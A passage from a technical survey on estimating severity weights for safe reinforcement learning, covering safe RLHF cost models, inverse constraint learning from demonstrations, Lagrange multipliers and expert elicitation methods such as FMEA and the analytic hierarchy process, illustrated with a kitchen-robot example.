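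*Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Kline and Wei, 2026) and *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) also treat labels on language-model conversations as comparisons with a "virtual trajectory" on the boundary of the constraint. In both methods, several judges label the same rollout. Applying the formula in reverse to the share who call it harmless gives the rollout's distance from the limit. For example, if 73 per cent of judges call a rollout harmful, it lies about 1 unit beyond the limit.

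The proofs in both papers assume that judges answer according to a known formula, so both methods use the judges' agreement to measure how far a rollout is from the limit. One problem is that unanimous judges would again put the rollout infinitely far from the limit. Both methods avoid this by assuming that costs have a known maximum. When the share of judges who reject a rollout is more extreme than that maximum implies, Liu and colleagues replace it with the share that corresponds to the maximum, while Chen and colleagues extend the formula in a straight line from that point. The assumed maximum therefore partly determines how bad a unanimously rejected rollout looks.

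The label gives the learned cost a fixed point that comparisons can't provide. It can also reveal the ratio of two severity weights if the rollouts come close to the limit in different ways. Suppose the engineer shows judges summaries of 100 kitchen rollouts and asks whether each record is acceptable. If judges split evenly on a record of 60 bumps and on a record of 3 bruises, both lie at the limit. A bruise is then as bad as 20 bumps, so P is safer than Q.

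This stops working for a failure that is unacceptable even once. If every judge rejects a record with a single broken wrist, the engineer learns that a broken wrist is worse than 60 bumps, but not whether it is worse than 600. Labels on single rollouts can be even less informative, because a strict judge might reject every rollout with a bump or a bruise. If each failure occurs in a different rollout, P then has 38 unsafe rollouts and Q has 4, the same totals as giving every failure a weight of 1.

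### Why rare, very costly rollouts look too cheap

Training limits the average cost, which a few high-cost rollouts can dominate. Li and colleagues expect this to be common in robotics, because one failure often leads to another. For example, a robot that has hit an obstacle is likely to be in a bad position and hit more. Most rollouts then have low costs, and a few have very high ones. The standard model tends to learn a more symmetric spread of costs, with the high ones closer to the rest.

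Suppose the true limit is 20 and a policy produces ten rollouts, nine with a cost of 10 and one with a cost of 200. The average is 29, so the policy is unsafe. A learned cost function with a limit of 0 might assign −1 to each of the nine and 2 to the bad one. This ranks every rollout correctly and puts each on the right side of the limit, but the learned average is −0.7, so training would accept the policy. In the kitchen, compressing large costs in this way would favour Q, whose harm is concentrated in two rollouts.

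The comparisons contain little that could correct the mistake. In their robot tests, Li and colleagues generated answers from the simulator's true cost, and their method assumes noise-free feedback. A noise-free judge calls a rollout with a cost of 200 worse than one with a cost of 21, and gives the same answer when the costs are 22 and 21. Real judges would probably disagree more often about the second pair, and that disagreement would give some information about cost size. The standard model might therefore do better, or at least differently, with people's answers than it did in these tests.

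### The dead zone

Li and colleagues change the loss for unsafe rollouts from ln(1 + e^−Ĉ) to

ln(1 + e^−(Ĉ − δ)).

The interval from 0 to δ is the dead zone. Training now pushes the costs of unsafe rollouts toward values above δ, instead of only above 0. At a learned cost of 2, the upward push is 0.12 without a dead zone and 0.27 with a δ of 1, so unsafe rollouts end up with higher costs. Li and colleagues prove that each unsafe rollout's cost stays higher throughout training with a dead zone than without one. Their proof treats each cost as a separate number changed only by the safety label. In a real network, all the rollouts share the same parameters, and the comparisons change those parameters too.

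The main tests used simulated robots that had to reach a target (Goal), push a box to a target (Push) or press the right button (Button) while avoiding obstacles. Every collision added 1 to the true cost. Each method received 20,000 simulated answers. The table shows the average true cost per episode after training, and the reward on the Goal task.

| Cost used to train the policy | Goal (limit 20) | Push (limit 35) | Button (limit 40) | Reward on Goal |
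|---|---|---|---|---|
| True cost | 20.70 | 36.17 | 38.25 | 23.50 |
| Standard Bradley-Terry model with labels | 26.97 | 41.85 | 50.78 | 24.26 |
| Li and colleagues' method | 18.50 | 34.86 | 37.51 | 23.41 |
| Cost of 0 or 1 at each step | 8.20 | 20.05 | 4.26 | 5.78 |

The standard model exceeded the limit on all three tasks, although its learned cost was almost exactly at the limit. The binary-cost method instead overestimated costs when it had to learn from whole rollouts, and its policies became so cautious that they achieved little.

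Checking prediction accuracy would not have revealed the problem. On the Button task, the standard model was right in 82 per cent of cases and Li and colleagues' model in 80 per cent, yet the policy trained with the standard model exceeded the limit by more than a quarter. Besides checking how often a learned cost function agrees with the labels, a designer should compare its average with an independent measure of harm, such as collision counts weighted by hand.

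The result depends on the size of the dead zone, δ. A δ of 0.1 helped only slightly, 1 worked best, and 2 made the policies overcautious and distorted the spread of costs. Li and colleagues could tell which setting worked best because they had the true costs to compare against, which a team with only people's labels would not have.

The method adjusts δ during training, using new labels, until the predicted share of unsafe rollouts matches the labelled share. This share doesn't measure how large the cost of an unsafe rollout should be. In the example with ten rollouts, the predicted and labelled shares are both one in ten, so the method leaves δ unchanged. Even if a δ of 1 raised the bad rollout's cost from 2 to 3, the average would still be negative, at −0.6. The model would reject the policy only if that rollout's cost exceeded 9, and the safe-or-unsafe labels don't provide that number.

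The new labels still mattered. When Li and colleagues fitted the cost function only to data collected beforehand, the true cost on Goal was 22.70, above the limit of 20. A policy reaches new situations as it learns, and a cost function fitted only to earlier data can assign them the wrong cost.

A third term in their loss spreads out the cost function's values, because a policy learns slowly from costs that are nearly equal. With a moderate weight on this term, the final reward on Goal was 23.4, compared with 20.7 without it. The term is a sensible training aid, but it stretches the costs for a reason unrelated to how bad the failures are, so the fitted costs should not be interpreted as severity weights.

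One experiment did use answers from people, taken from an existing dataset of judgments about language-model responses. With another language model as the judge, the new method's responses won 82.1 per cent of comparisons on harmlessness, while the standard approach's won 76.5 per cent.

### When rankings outweigh a label

Comparisons and labels can also pull against each other. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, give a toy example with invented labels on language-model responses. One response is very safe and has a fixed learned cost of −0.9. Another also has a safe label, but every comparison ranks it as the more harmful of the two. Each comparison pushes its cost up and each label pulls it down. If N is the number of comparisons and K the number of labels, its cost Ĉ settles where the forces balance:

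K / (1 + e^−Ĉ) = N / (1 + e^(Ĉ + 0.9)).

With two comparisons per label, Ĉ is about 0.1, so the model classifies the response as unsafe even though it is labeled safe. Pandit and colleagues point out that K responses form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so five responses give ten comparisons and five labels, which is enough to cause this error. The ratio of comparisons to labels rises with more responses.

The example depends on fixing the safer response's cost at −0.9. If that cost could move too, the fit could give the two responses costs of, say, −6 and −3, which would satisfy the comparisons and the labels far better. The example also leaves out comparisons with worse responses, which would pull the other response's cost back down. So the conflict arises only if something keeps the costs close together, such as a regulariser or a network that can't tell the responses apart well.

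The designer can also control the ratio of comparisons to labels. In Li and colleagues' data, each rollout in a comparison has its own label. With one comparison per label, the toy response is −0.45, safely below the limit. An engineer with many more comparisons than labels can get a similar effect by weighting each label more heavily in the loss. After the fit, it also helps to list every rollout that has a safe label but a positive learned cost.

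Pandit and colleagues removed the conflict more drastically, by dropping the rankings and training a classifier on harmful-or-harmless labels alone. This discards the information that severity weights need because, as they acknowledge, it treats safety as a yes-or-no matter and doesn't capture degrees of harm.

### Spreading one label over a rollout

A single label on a whole rollout doesn't show which moment made the rollout unsafe. A policy learns more easily from a cost at each time step, so the label has to be divided among the steps.

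Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, do this with probabilities. Their model assumes that a violation can't be undone: once a rollout has become unacceptable, it stays unacceptable. The probability that it is still acceptable after T steps is then a product,

P(still acceptable) = p₁ × p₂ × … × p_T,

where each factor lies between 0 and 1. A factor near 1 means that the step did little damage, and a low factor marks a step that probably caused the rejection. The cost of step t is −ln(p_t), so the costs add up across the rollout. If three steps have factors of 0.99, 0.20 and 0.95, the rollout has a 19 per cent chance of being acceptable, and the costs are 0.01, 1.61 and 0.05. The middle step gets nearly all of the blame.

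The network learns these factors from many labelled rollouts. Movements that also appear in accepted rollouts get factors near 1, and movements that appear mostly in rejected ones get low factors. Training then requires a chosen share of rollouts, such as 90 per cent, to be acceptable. This requirement becomes a limit of −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, on the average cost.

Low and colleagues tested the method on 12 simulated tasks with a true limit of 25. The average true cost stayed below the limit on all 12 tasks, but on only five with a simpler model designed to learn the cost and the limit directly. The simpler model's predictions don't change when the same amount is added to both a rollout's total cost and the limit, which is a familiar weakness.

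The labels in these tests came from the simulator's true cost. Depending on the task, the model received a label every 5 or 20 steps indicating whether the rollout had stayed within the limit so far. With a label every 20 steps, a 1,000-step rollout could have 50 labels, which locate the moment of violation much more precisely than a single label would, but a person would have to stop the video 50 times to provide them.

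In a small study, a person watched a simulated running robot and marked whether it fell within 150 steps. With 100 labelled rollouts per training run, the method avoided falls more often than the two alternatives. Falls are easy to see, though, and labelling them requires no judgment about how much harm is too much.

The costs of individual steps are useful for training but poor severity weights. They tend to peak near the step where the true total crosses the limit. If a kitchen rollout becomes unacceptable at its third bump, that bump can get most of the cost, although it did no more damage than either of the first two. A bruise after the third bump may get almost none, because the rollout has already failed. Low and colleagues describe the costs as substitutes that help to control the robot, and don't claim to recover the hidden true costs.

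Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, adjust the policy directly instead of learning a cost function. They argue that errors in a learned cost accumulate over a long task. Their method makes movements from safe segments more likely and movements from unsafe ones less likely, and uses comparisons to identify which segments did the task better. Most of their tests used labels from a simulator, but for two simulated driving tasks people supplied both the comparisons and the safety labels.

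On those two tasks, the method drove safely in 87 and 83 per cent of drives, compared with 70 and 55 per cent for a method that first learned a reward and a cost, and 80 and 73 per cent for a policy trained only on people's overall preferences, with no separate safety labels. Each figure comes from 30 drives, 10 in each of three training runs, so the gap between 87 and 80 per cent is about two drives. The method gives every unsafe segment the same weight, so a scraped kerb counts as much as a crash. It also never produces a cost function, so an engineer has no severity weights to inspect or correct.

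## Inferring constraints and penalties from safe demonstrations

Learning from demonstrations requires only someone who can do the task well, whereas comparisons and labels require people to look at failures and judge them. If a person steers a robot arm the long way round a visitor's hand fifty times, the detours are evidence that avoiding the hand matters, even though nobody got hurt. Inverse constraint learning turns such detours into a constraint or a penalty. It can be good at finding what a robot should avoid, but it reveals much less about how bad each hazard is.

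### From detours to a constraint

Most methods start with a known reward, such as −1 for every step the robot takes. They then look for places where the demonstrator gave up reward for no visible reason. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. Find the policy that earns the most reward under the constraints inferred so far. In the first round there are none, so the robot heads straight for its goal.
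2. Compare this policy with the demonstrations. If the policy goes somewhere that the demonstrator never went, add a constraint there.
3. Repeat until the policy behaves like the demonstrator.

The reward has to be known because a detour could otherwise mean that the demonstrator was rewarded for visiting the far side of the table. Even with a known reward, many constraints fit the same demonstrations. The strictest forbids everything the demonstrator didn't do, so it fits the data perfectly but is useless in other situations. Researchers therefore look for a small constraint that explains the detours.

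### The maximum-entropy likelihood

Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned this search into a statistical problem. They assume that a demonstrator usually picks routes with a high reward, but not always the best one. If R(ξ) is the reward of a route ξ, and C is the set of constraints, then

P(ξ) = e^βR(ξ) / Z(C) if C permits the route, and 0 if it doesn't.

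Z(C) is the sum of e^βR over all permitted routes, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. A higher β means a more consistent demonstrator. The probability of a set of independent demonstrations is the product of their probabilities.

The demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, so a constraint can make them more probable only by reducing Z(C). A constraint reduces Z(C) by removing routes that the demonstrator could have taken but didn't, and the reduction is larger when those routes have high rewards. The best constraint removes the most probability without forbidding any demonstration.

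Suppose the arm can carry a cup to the sink by three routes, β is 1, and each step lowers the reward by 1. In all five demonstrations, the person takes the route across the clear part of the table.

| Route | Steps | No constraint | Hand forbidden | Hand and cupboard forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over the visitor's hand | 10 | 98.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Across the clear table | 14 | 1.8% | 88.1% | 100% |
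| Past the cupboard door | 16 | 0.2% | 11.9% | 0% |

Without a constraint, five demonstrations like these have a probability of about two in a billion. Forbidding the space over the hand raises it to 53 per cent. Forbidding only the space by the cupboard would hardly change the probability, because few people would take the longest route anyway.

The number of possible combinations of constraints quickly becomes too large to search, so Scobee and Sastry's algorithm adds constraints greedily, each time picking the one that removes the most remaining probability. They prove that the resulting set removes at least 63 per cent as much probability as the best set of the same size. The algorithm stops when another constraint would barely improve the match between predicted and demonstrated routes, measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence.

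The stopping threshold affects which constraints the algorithm adds. In the kitchen, the divergence starts at 4.02, falls to 0.13 when the algorithm forbids the hand, and would fall to 0 if it also forbade the cupboard. With a threshold of 0.1, which Scobee and Sastry used in their main tests, the algorithm would add the cupboard too. But a person who didn't care about the cupboard would still have a 53 per cent chance of avoiding it in all five demonstrations. In their simulations, more demonstrations and a higher threshold both reduced such false constraints.

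Those simulations used a 9-by-9 grid and up to 100 demonstrations. The algorithm found most of the true constraints, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which nobody would have done anyway because the goal was to the right of the start. This is a serious limitation for a list of hazards, because a gas flame in a corner that no task passes through would get no weight from the demonstrations, however dangerous it is.

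In a second test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. The researchers first learned a reward from people crossing the same floor without the obstacle. The algorithm then correctly inferred from the detours that there was an obstacle in the middle, but it missed some of the squares the obstacle covered and marked three free squares.

### Soft constraints and learned costs

Scobee and Sastry infer hard constraints, so a single demonstration that touches the cupboard rules out any constraint against touching it, even if the other 99 stay well clear. A soft constraint limits the average cost, so a demonstrator who occasionally bumps the cupboard can still satisfy it.

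The usual method learns a cost function c and a multiplier λ, and subtracts λc from the reward. The policy depends only on the product λc, so doubling every cost and the budget while halving the multiplier leaves the policy unchanged. The size of a learned cost is therefore arbitrary, like the unit of a Bradley-Terry score.

A list of forbidden squares doesn't work for robots that move continuously. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes how later researchers replaced it with a neural network that estimates the probability φ that each movement is permitted. The cost of a rollout is the sum of −ln φ over its movements. Training raises φ for movements in the demonstrations and lowers it for movements the current policy makes. A high cost therefore means that a movement is easy to tell apart from the demonstrations, so a harmless wave at the ceiling might get a higher cost than brushing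 against a person's hand.

*Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods on simulated highway driving and on simulated robots that had to stay on one side of a line. No method was best on every task. The paper's own variational method, which estimates a range of plausible constraints rather than a single one, never broke the true constraint in test runs on one robot but broke it in 59 per cent of runs on another.

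The researchers also tested demonstrations that weren't entirely safe. On one robot, 20, 50 or 80 per cent of the demonstrations contained violations, and the learned policies broke the constraint more often as that share rose. These violations were accidents caused by random movements the researchers had inserted, so a method that treated them as choices would wrongly conclude that the demonstrator didn't much mind breaking the constraint.

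In another test, the methods had to recover two driving constraints at once, a maximum speed and a minimum distance to other cars. The violation rates stayed about the same as with one constraint, but the cars earned much less reward. In all these tests the true cost was 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, so a method could pass them perfectly without learning which violation was worse.

### Methods from 2026

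Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, infer constraints from routes the demonstrator could have taken but did not. They first learn a model of how the robot moves, using only safe demonstrations. They then randomly alter short stretches of a demonstration and use the model to predict what would have happened. If an altered stretch would have earned more reward, they treat it as unsafe, because an optimal demonstrator would otherwise have taken it.

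This avoids having to collect unsafe data. The main rival method received 200,000 recorded movements from policies that might break the constraint, in addition to 50,000 safe ones, and still did worse. In four simulated mazes, the overlap between the learned and true unsafe regions averaged 0.71 for the new method and 0.43 for its rival, where 1 is a perfect match. On five simulated robots, the new method reduced time steps in violation by 35 to 97 per cent. For one four-legged robot, violations fell from about 88 steps per thousand to about 3.

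The method discards the information about severity in its altered routes. If a forbidden shortcut would have saved 30 steps, the demonstrator gave up more to avoid it than if it would have saved one. Zhang and colleagues keep every shortcut that would have earned a higher reward and give them all the same weight. They then train the costs so that each shortcut's average cost exceeds a chosen margin, and this margin largely determines the size of the learned costs.

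*Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (Papadopoulos and Vouros, 2026) presents *SafeQIL*, which penalizes unfamiliar states without inferring an explicit constraint. A classifier estimates the probability that a state belongs to the demonstrations, and the penalty is the negative natural logarithm of that estimate. An estimate of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and an estimate of 0.01 gives 4.61. The method also limits the reward predicted from unfamiliar states, to discourage the robot from entering them.

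Unlike most research in this area, the tests used demonstrations from people, who steered simulated robots with a keyboard. Each method had 40 demonstrations per task. The table gives the average cost per episode, with the reward in brackets. The variational method is the one from the 2022 benchmark.

| Task | People | No constraint | Variational method | *SafeQIL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 0 (11.4) | 49 (27.5) | 63 (21.9) | 34 (5.3) |
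| Drive in a circle | 0 (24.3) | 392 (58.8) | 5 (26.3) | 29 (27.1) |
| Press a button | 0 (14.1) | 299 (19.5) | 35 (−14.1) | 70 (−3.8) |
| Push a box | 0 (7.5) | 245 (1.5) | 56 (−9.1) | 57 (−0.6) |

On the first task, the variational method was less safe than training with no constraint. The variational method builds on a different training algorithm, which had a cost of 57 without any constraint, so the comparison is a little unfair, but the inferred constraint clearly didn't help. *SafeQIL* had a lower cost than unconstrained training on every task, though on the button task its cost varied greatly between training runs. The people had no violations and earned more reward than *SafeQIL* on three of the four tasks, so 40 good examples were far from enough to reproduce their behavior.

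### How much a detour reveals

Suppose crossing a region saves 4 steps and carries a penalty of p steps. A perfectly consistent demonstrator detours whenever p is above 4. If we see only detours, we learn only that p is above 4.

The maximum-entropy model allows for some inconsistency. With only two routes to choose from, it becomes

P(detour) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(p − 4)).

If β is 1 (a unit temperature) and the demonstrator detours in 50 of 50 trials, the 95 per cent lower bound on the detour probability is the smallest value that would produce such a run at least 5 per cent of the time. This is the fiftieth root of 0.05, or about 0.942. Its log-odds are about 2.8, so p is at least 4 + 2.8, or about 6.8.

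There is no upper bound, for the same reason that unanimous judges produce infinite scores, so a regulariser would again determine the estimate. More trials of the same kind raise the lower bound only slightly, to 9.1 with 500 detours in 500 trials and to 11.4 with 5,000 in 5,000. A longer detour raises it much more, to 32.8 if the demonstrator goes 30 steps out of the way in 50 of 50 trials.

The bounds also depend on β. If the demonstrator is half as consistent (β = 0.5), 50 detours of 4 steps put the penalty above 9.6, because a less consistent person who never crosses must have a stronger reason not to. If β is 2, the bound is 5.4.

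Now suppose the demonstrator always goes 4 steps out of the way to avoid either a cupboard door or a visitor's hand. Both penalties are then above 6.8, but the demonstrations would look the same whether they were 7 and 700 or 700 and 7. An engineer therefore can't use these demonstrations to determine whether a bruise is more than 18 times as bad as a bump.

Demonstrations give an upper bound on a penalty only when the demonstrator accepts the violation. Suppose avoiding the cupboard takes one extra step, and the demonstrator bumps it in 25 of 50 trials. The estimated penalty for a bump is then 1 step, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.45 to 1.55. If the same person takes 30 extra steps around the hand every time, the penalty for a bruise is above 32.8 steps. Dividing 32.8 by 1.55 gives a ratio of at least 21, which favours P. This comparison needs only a lower bound for the bruise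 and an upper bound for the bump, so no demonstration has to include a bruised hand.

That result isn't very robust. If β is 0.5, the upper bound for the bump rises to 2.1 and the lower bound for the bruise rises to 35.6, so the ratio could be as low as 17, just under the break-even ratio. The engineer would need to estimate β by offering detours of several lengths and measuring how quickly the choices change with the detour's length.

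The calculation also assumes that crossing a region always causes the failure. If passing close to a hand bruises it only one time in ten, a penalty of 33 steps for passing close corresponds to a penalty of 330 steps for the bruise. The calculation should use the probability the demonstrator had in mind, which may be wrong. The demonstrator may also have avoided the hand out of politeness, or because the camera had a better view from the other side.

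### Multipliers as prices

Constrained training gives each limit a Lagrange multiplier, which looks like a ready-made severity weight. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2023) proves that, under mild conditions, the constrained problem has the same solution as an unconstrained one that subtracts the multiplier times the cost from the reward, so the multiplier acts as a penalty in that task.

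But it measures how much the robot loses because of the limit, and that depends on the task. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour give an example with two actions, which can be restated as a kitchen robot choosing between a short route past the cupboard and a long one around it. The limit allows the short route in at most 75 per cent of runs. The robot maximises its reward plus a bonus for varying its choices. In their example, the reward is 2 for the short route and 0 for the long one. The other rows use the same formula.

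| Reward for the short route | Share taking it with no limit | Share taking it with the limit | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 0 |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 99% | 75% | 3.90 |

When the limit binds, the multiplier is the reward minus 1.10, which is ln(0.75/0.25). It measures how much more the robot could achieve if the limit were loosened. At a reward of 2, raising the limit from 75 to 76 per cent would add about 0.009. The cupboard is equally fragile in every row, and the multiplier rises only because the robot has more to gain by exceeding the limit.

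If the robot gains nothing by going near a hand, the limit on bruises has a multiplier of 0, however bad a bruise is. A multiplier would match a severity weight only if a designer had set the limit so that the harm from the last permitted failure equaled the robot's gain from it, which would require already knowing the weight.

Demonstrations are also harder to interpret when a constraint is active, meaning that the demonstrator is right at the limit. The robot behaves identically in the second and third rows of the table, so an observer who knows the limit but not the reward can't tell whether the reward is 2, 5 or any other value above 1.10. Without the limit, the observer could have told the two rewards apart, because the shares would have been 88 and 99 per cent. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that this loss of information is general.

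Inverse constraint learning usually assumes the reward is known and infers the constraint, rather than the reverse. If an engineer specifies the wrong reward, the inferred penalty will also be wrong. For example, someone who sees the 75 per cent share and ignores the limit would infer a penalty of 0.90 if they assumed the short route was worth 2, but 3.90 if they assumed it was worth 5.

### Moving to another task

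Treating a detour as evidence of a constraint rather than a penalty makes no difference in the original task, but it can in the next one. The survey by Liu and colleagues gives an example with two paths. The shorter one passes through a certain state and earns 10, while the longer one avoids that state and earns 9. The expert always takes the longer one. Either a ban on the state or a penalty of slightly more than 1 would explain this.

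With a penalty of 1.5, the shorter path is worth 8.5, so the robot correctly prefers the longer one at 9. In a new environment where the longer path earns only 8, the robot with the penalty takes the shorter path through the state the expert avoided, while the robot with the ban still takes the longer one.

This is a good argument for constraints when the state contains somebody's hand, but it is less convincing for a cupboard door, because a ban would make the robot take any detour, however long, to prevent a scratch. The penalty also failed only because it was so small. A penalty of 100 fits the expert's behaviour equally well and would have transferred. The demonstrations give only a lower bound of 1, and an algorithm that chooses a penalty just above it in effect assumes that the expert barely cared.

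### States from which failure is unavoidable

In *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove that under idealised conditions, inverse constraint learning recovers all the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than just the failure states themselves. Control engineers call this set a backward reachable tube.

Safe demonstrations can't distinguish a rule against hitting a hand from a rule against getting into positions where hitting it is inevitable. Both rules lead to the same behaviour, because someone who never hits the hand also never gets into such a position. The proof also assumes that demonstrators vary their behaviour enough to visit every state that is still safe, which real demonstrators don't do.

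The size of the set depends on the robot. An arm moving towards a hand at 1 metre per second needs 10 centimetres to stop if it can brake at 5 metres per second squared, and 25 centimetres if it can brake at only 2. The forbidden zone in front of the hand is therefore 15 centimetres deeper for the arm with weaker brakes, even though a bruise is equally bad in both cases.

Qadri and colleagues found the same pattern in simulation. They trained policies to drive two cars around a circular obstacle and learned a constraint for each car from about 200 demonstrations. For the agile car, which could turn and change speed quickly, the learned region was close to the obstacle. For the sluggish car, it was larger and roughly matched the true set of states from which a crash was unavoidable.

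A constraint learned on an agile robot can be used on a sluggish one without making it too cautious, because the learned region is close to the real hazard and the sluggish robot can calculate its own stopping distance. A constraint learned on a sluggish robot makes an agile one avoid places where it would have been safe. A constraint learned on a moderately agile robot also makes a sluggish one too cautious, because the sluggish robot adds its own stopping distance to the one already in the constraint.

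The learned cost could be the same for a near miss and an injury, which is a problem for severity weights. An arm that is 8 centimetres from a hand and can't stop in time is inside the learned region, just like an arm pressing on the hand. If the visitor pulls the hand away before contact, the robot has not bruised anyone, but a score based on the learned cost would still record a failure.

### Getting more from demonstrations

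Using several tasks helps with some of these problems. If the same hazards are present while people fetch cups, wipe the table and load the dishwasher, any place they pass through in one task can't be forbidden in the others, which rules out many false constraints. Detours also vary in length between tasks, and the longest one that people consistently take gives the highest lower bound on the penalty. If people avoid the hazard every time, the demonstrations don't give an upper bound.

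To separate a hazard from the stopping distance around it, Qadri and colleagues suggest collecting demonstrations from robots with different dynamics. Each robot's demonstrations would give a forbidden region for that robot, and the overlap of all the regions should be close to the hazard. They leave testing this to future work.

Choosing the demonstrations carefully can reduce the number needed. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (Qiu, Chiu and Chou, 2025), an algorithm picks the start and goal of each new demonstration. It finds a point where its estimate of the forbidden region's edge is uncertain, then places the start and goal so that an efficient path between them should touch that edge. For three obstacle shapes and a simulated wheeled robot, the method classified 99.6 to 100 per cent of test points correctly, compared with 94.9 to 99.1 per cent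 for random starts and goals. It also made fewer errors than random starts and goals with a real seven-jointed arm.

Qiu and colleagues wanted to locate the constraint's boundary, but an engineer who wants severity weights should choose demonstrations that vary how hard the hazard is to avoid. The detour around the cupboard could start at one step, then double each time the demonstrator takes it, until they begin to accept some bumps. As with pairwise comparisons, the most useful trials are those in which the choice could go either way. For the hand, the detours would have to get very long, and most people would probably never choose to hit it. A simulator makes these trials harmless, but it also makes a bruise feel less real to the demonstrator.

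The last option is to add unsafe examples and rank them, as Papadimitriou and Brown did. Ranking one rollout with a bruise below one with a bump shows that the bruise is worse, which perfect demonstrations can't show, however many there are. The ratio between their weights still has to come from accepted violations, trade-off questions or people willing to state a number.

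## Eliciting weights from experts

The quickest way to get a severity weight is to ask someone who knows about robots or injuries. A small team of experts can rate a list of failures in an afternoon. Experts also set the 1996 disability weights and wrote the driving rulebooks. Some of what they estimate is factual, such as how often a contact causes a bruise or what a new cupboard door costs. How bad a bruise is compared with a scratched door is partly a value judgment, and expertise helps less with that.

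### Severity ranks

Many engineering teams already have severity numbers from failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The team lists the ways a product can fail and ranks each from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection. Multiplying the three ranks gives a risk priority number, and the team deals with the failures with the highest numbers first. In an example from *Risk analysis for long term disposal of radioactive nuclear waste* (2018), ranks of 5, 3 and 6 give 90.

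The ranks are ordinal, so their product depends on arbitrary labels. Suppose a bump has ranks of 2, 8 and 3, which multiply to 48, and a bruise has ranks of 6, 3 and 3, which multiply to 54, so the bruise gets attention first. If the team had numbered the bruise's severity level 5 instead of 6, the levels would still be in the same order, but the bruise's product would be 45 and the bump would come first. *PTCOG Treatment Efficiency Subcommittee Risk Assessment Report on Patient-Specific Quality Assurance* (2026), which analyses safety checks in radiotherapy, acknowledges that multiplying the ranks lacks formal validity and that averaging several raters' ranks isn't justified either.

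The errors can be large because each step on a rank scale often represents a multiple of the previous level. If each step means ten times the harm or ten times the frequency, a failure with severity 6 and frequency 1 carries a hundred times the risk of one with severity 2 and frequency 3, even though both products are 6. *Why 2 times 2 ain't necessarily 4* (2016) uses numerical values like those in published standards and finds scenarios with equal products whose risks differ by a factor of almost a thousand.

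Even if an engineer ignores the other two ranks and uses severity alone as the weight, a ten-point scale is too short for the kitchen example, just as the seven-point survey scale was, so Q wins whatever severity the team assigns to bruises. The severity scale also mixes harm with task failure. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) points out that it runs from annoyance through the loss of secondary and primary functions to the loss of safety.

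In *Application of an updated severity‐based FMEA approach to Radiation Therapy QA*, staff from several institutions rated 63 possible failures and reached consensus on severity and occurrence more easily than on detectability. But agreement within a team doesn't make its ratings accurate. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* compared a hospital team's ratings of failures involving two antibiotics with the hospital's incident reports. The team's severity and probability scores were much higher than those from the reports and didn't correlate significantly with them. The team also left out missed doses, the failure that staff reported most often. Incident reports are an imperfect standard because staff don't report everything, but incomplete reporting doesn't easily explain this omission.

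Car makers have moved away from multiplying ranks. In 2019 AIAG, an association of the American car industry, and its German counterpart published a joint handbook that replaces the risk priority number with tables of action priorities. A team looks up its combination of ranks to see how urgently it should act. However, whoever wrote the tables decided how to trade severity against frequency, and an action priority isn't a weight. IEC, the international body for electrical standards, added alternative ways of calculating the risk priority number and a method based on a matrix to the 2018 edition of its FMEA standard, IEC 60812.

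FMEA is still worth the modest effort for finding failures that nobody had thought of. The engineer can use its list of failures and get the weights another way.

### Ratio judgments and a scale that stops at 9

In the analytic hierarchy process, which Thomas Saaty developed in the 1970s, an expert compares every pair of outcomes and states directly how many times worse one is than the other, using whole numbers from 1 (equally bad) to 9 (vastly worse). Each ratio goes on one side of a matrix's diagonal, and its reciprocal goes on the other.

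Suppose an expert says that a broken cup is 3 times as bad as a bump and a bruise is 5 times as bad as a broken cup. These answers imply that a bruise is 15 times as bad as a bump. But the scale stops at 9, so the expert answers 9 when comparing the bruise and the bump directly.

| | Bump | Cup | Bruise | Geometric mean of the row | Weight (bump = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bump | 1 | 1/3 | 1/9 | 0.333 | 1 |
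| Cup | 3 | 1 | 1/5 | 0.843 | 2.5 |
| Bruise | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3.557 | 10.7 |

The weights come from the matrix's principal eigenvector, which for three outcomes is proportional to the geometric means of the rows. The bruise gets a weight of 10.7, a compromise between 9 and 15.

Saaty's consistency ratio is supposed to catch contradictory answers. With perfectly consistent answers about n outcomes, the matrix's largest eigenvalue λ equals n, and otherwise it is higher. The consistency index is

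CI = (λ − n)/(n − 1).

Here λ is 3.029, so CI is about 0.0145. The consistency ratio is CI divided by its average value for matrices with random answers, which is about 0.52 for three outcomes. The ratio here is about 0.03, below the usual limit of 0.1, even though the weight of a bruise is almost a third lower than the first two answers implied.

This error doesn't change the choice of policy, because 10.7 and 15 are both below the break-even ratio of 18. But if the expert thinks a bruise is 7 times as bad as a cup, the implied ratio is 21, which favours P. The expert still has to answer 9 for the direct comparison, and the method produces a weight of 11.9, which favours Q. The answers pass the consistency check, with a consistency ratio of 0.08.

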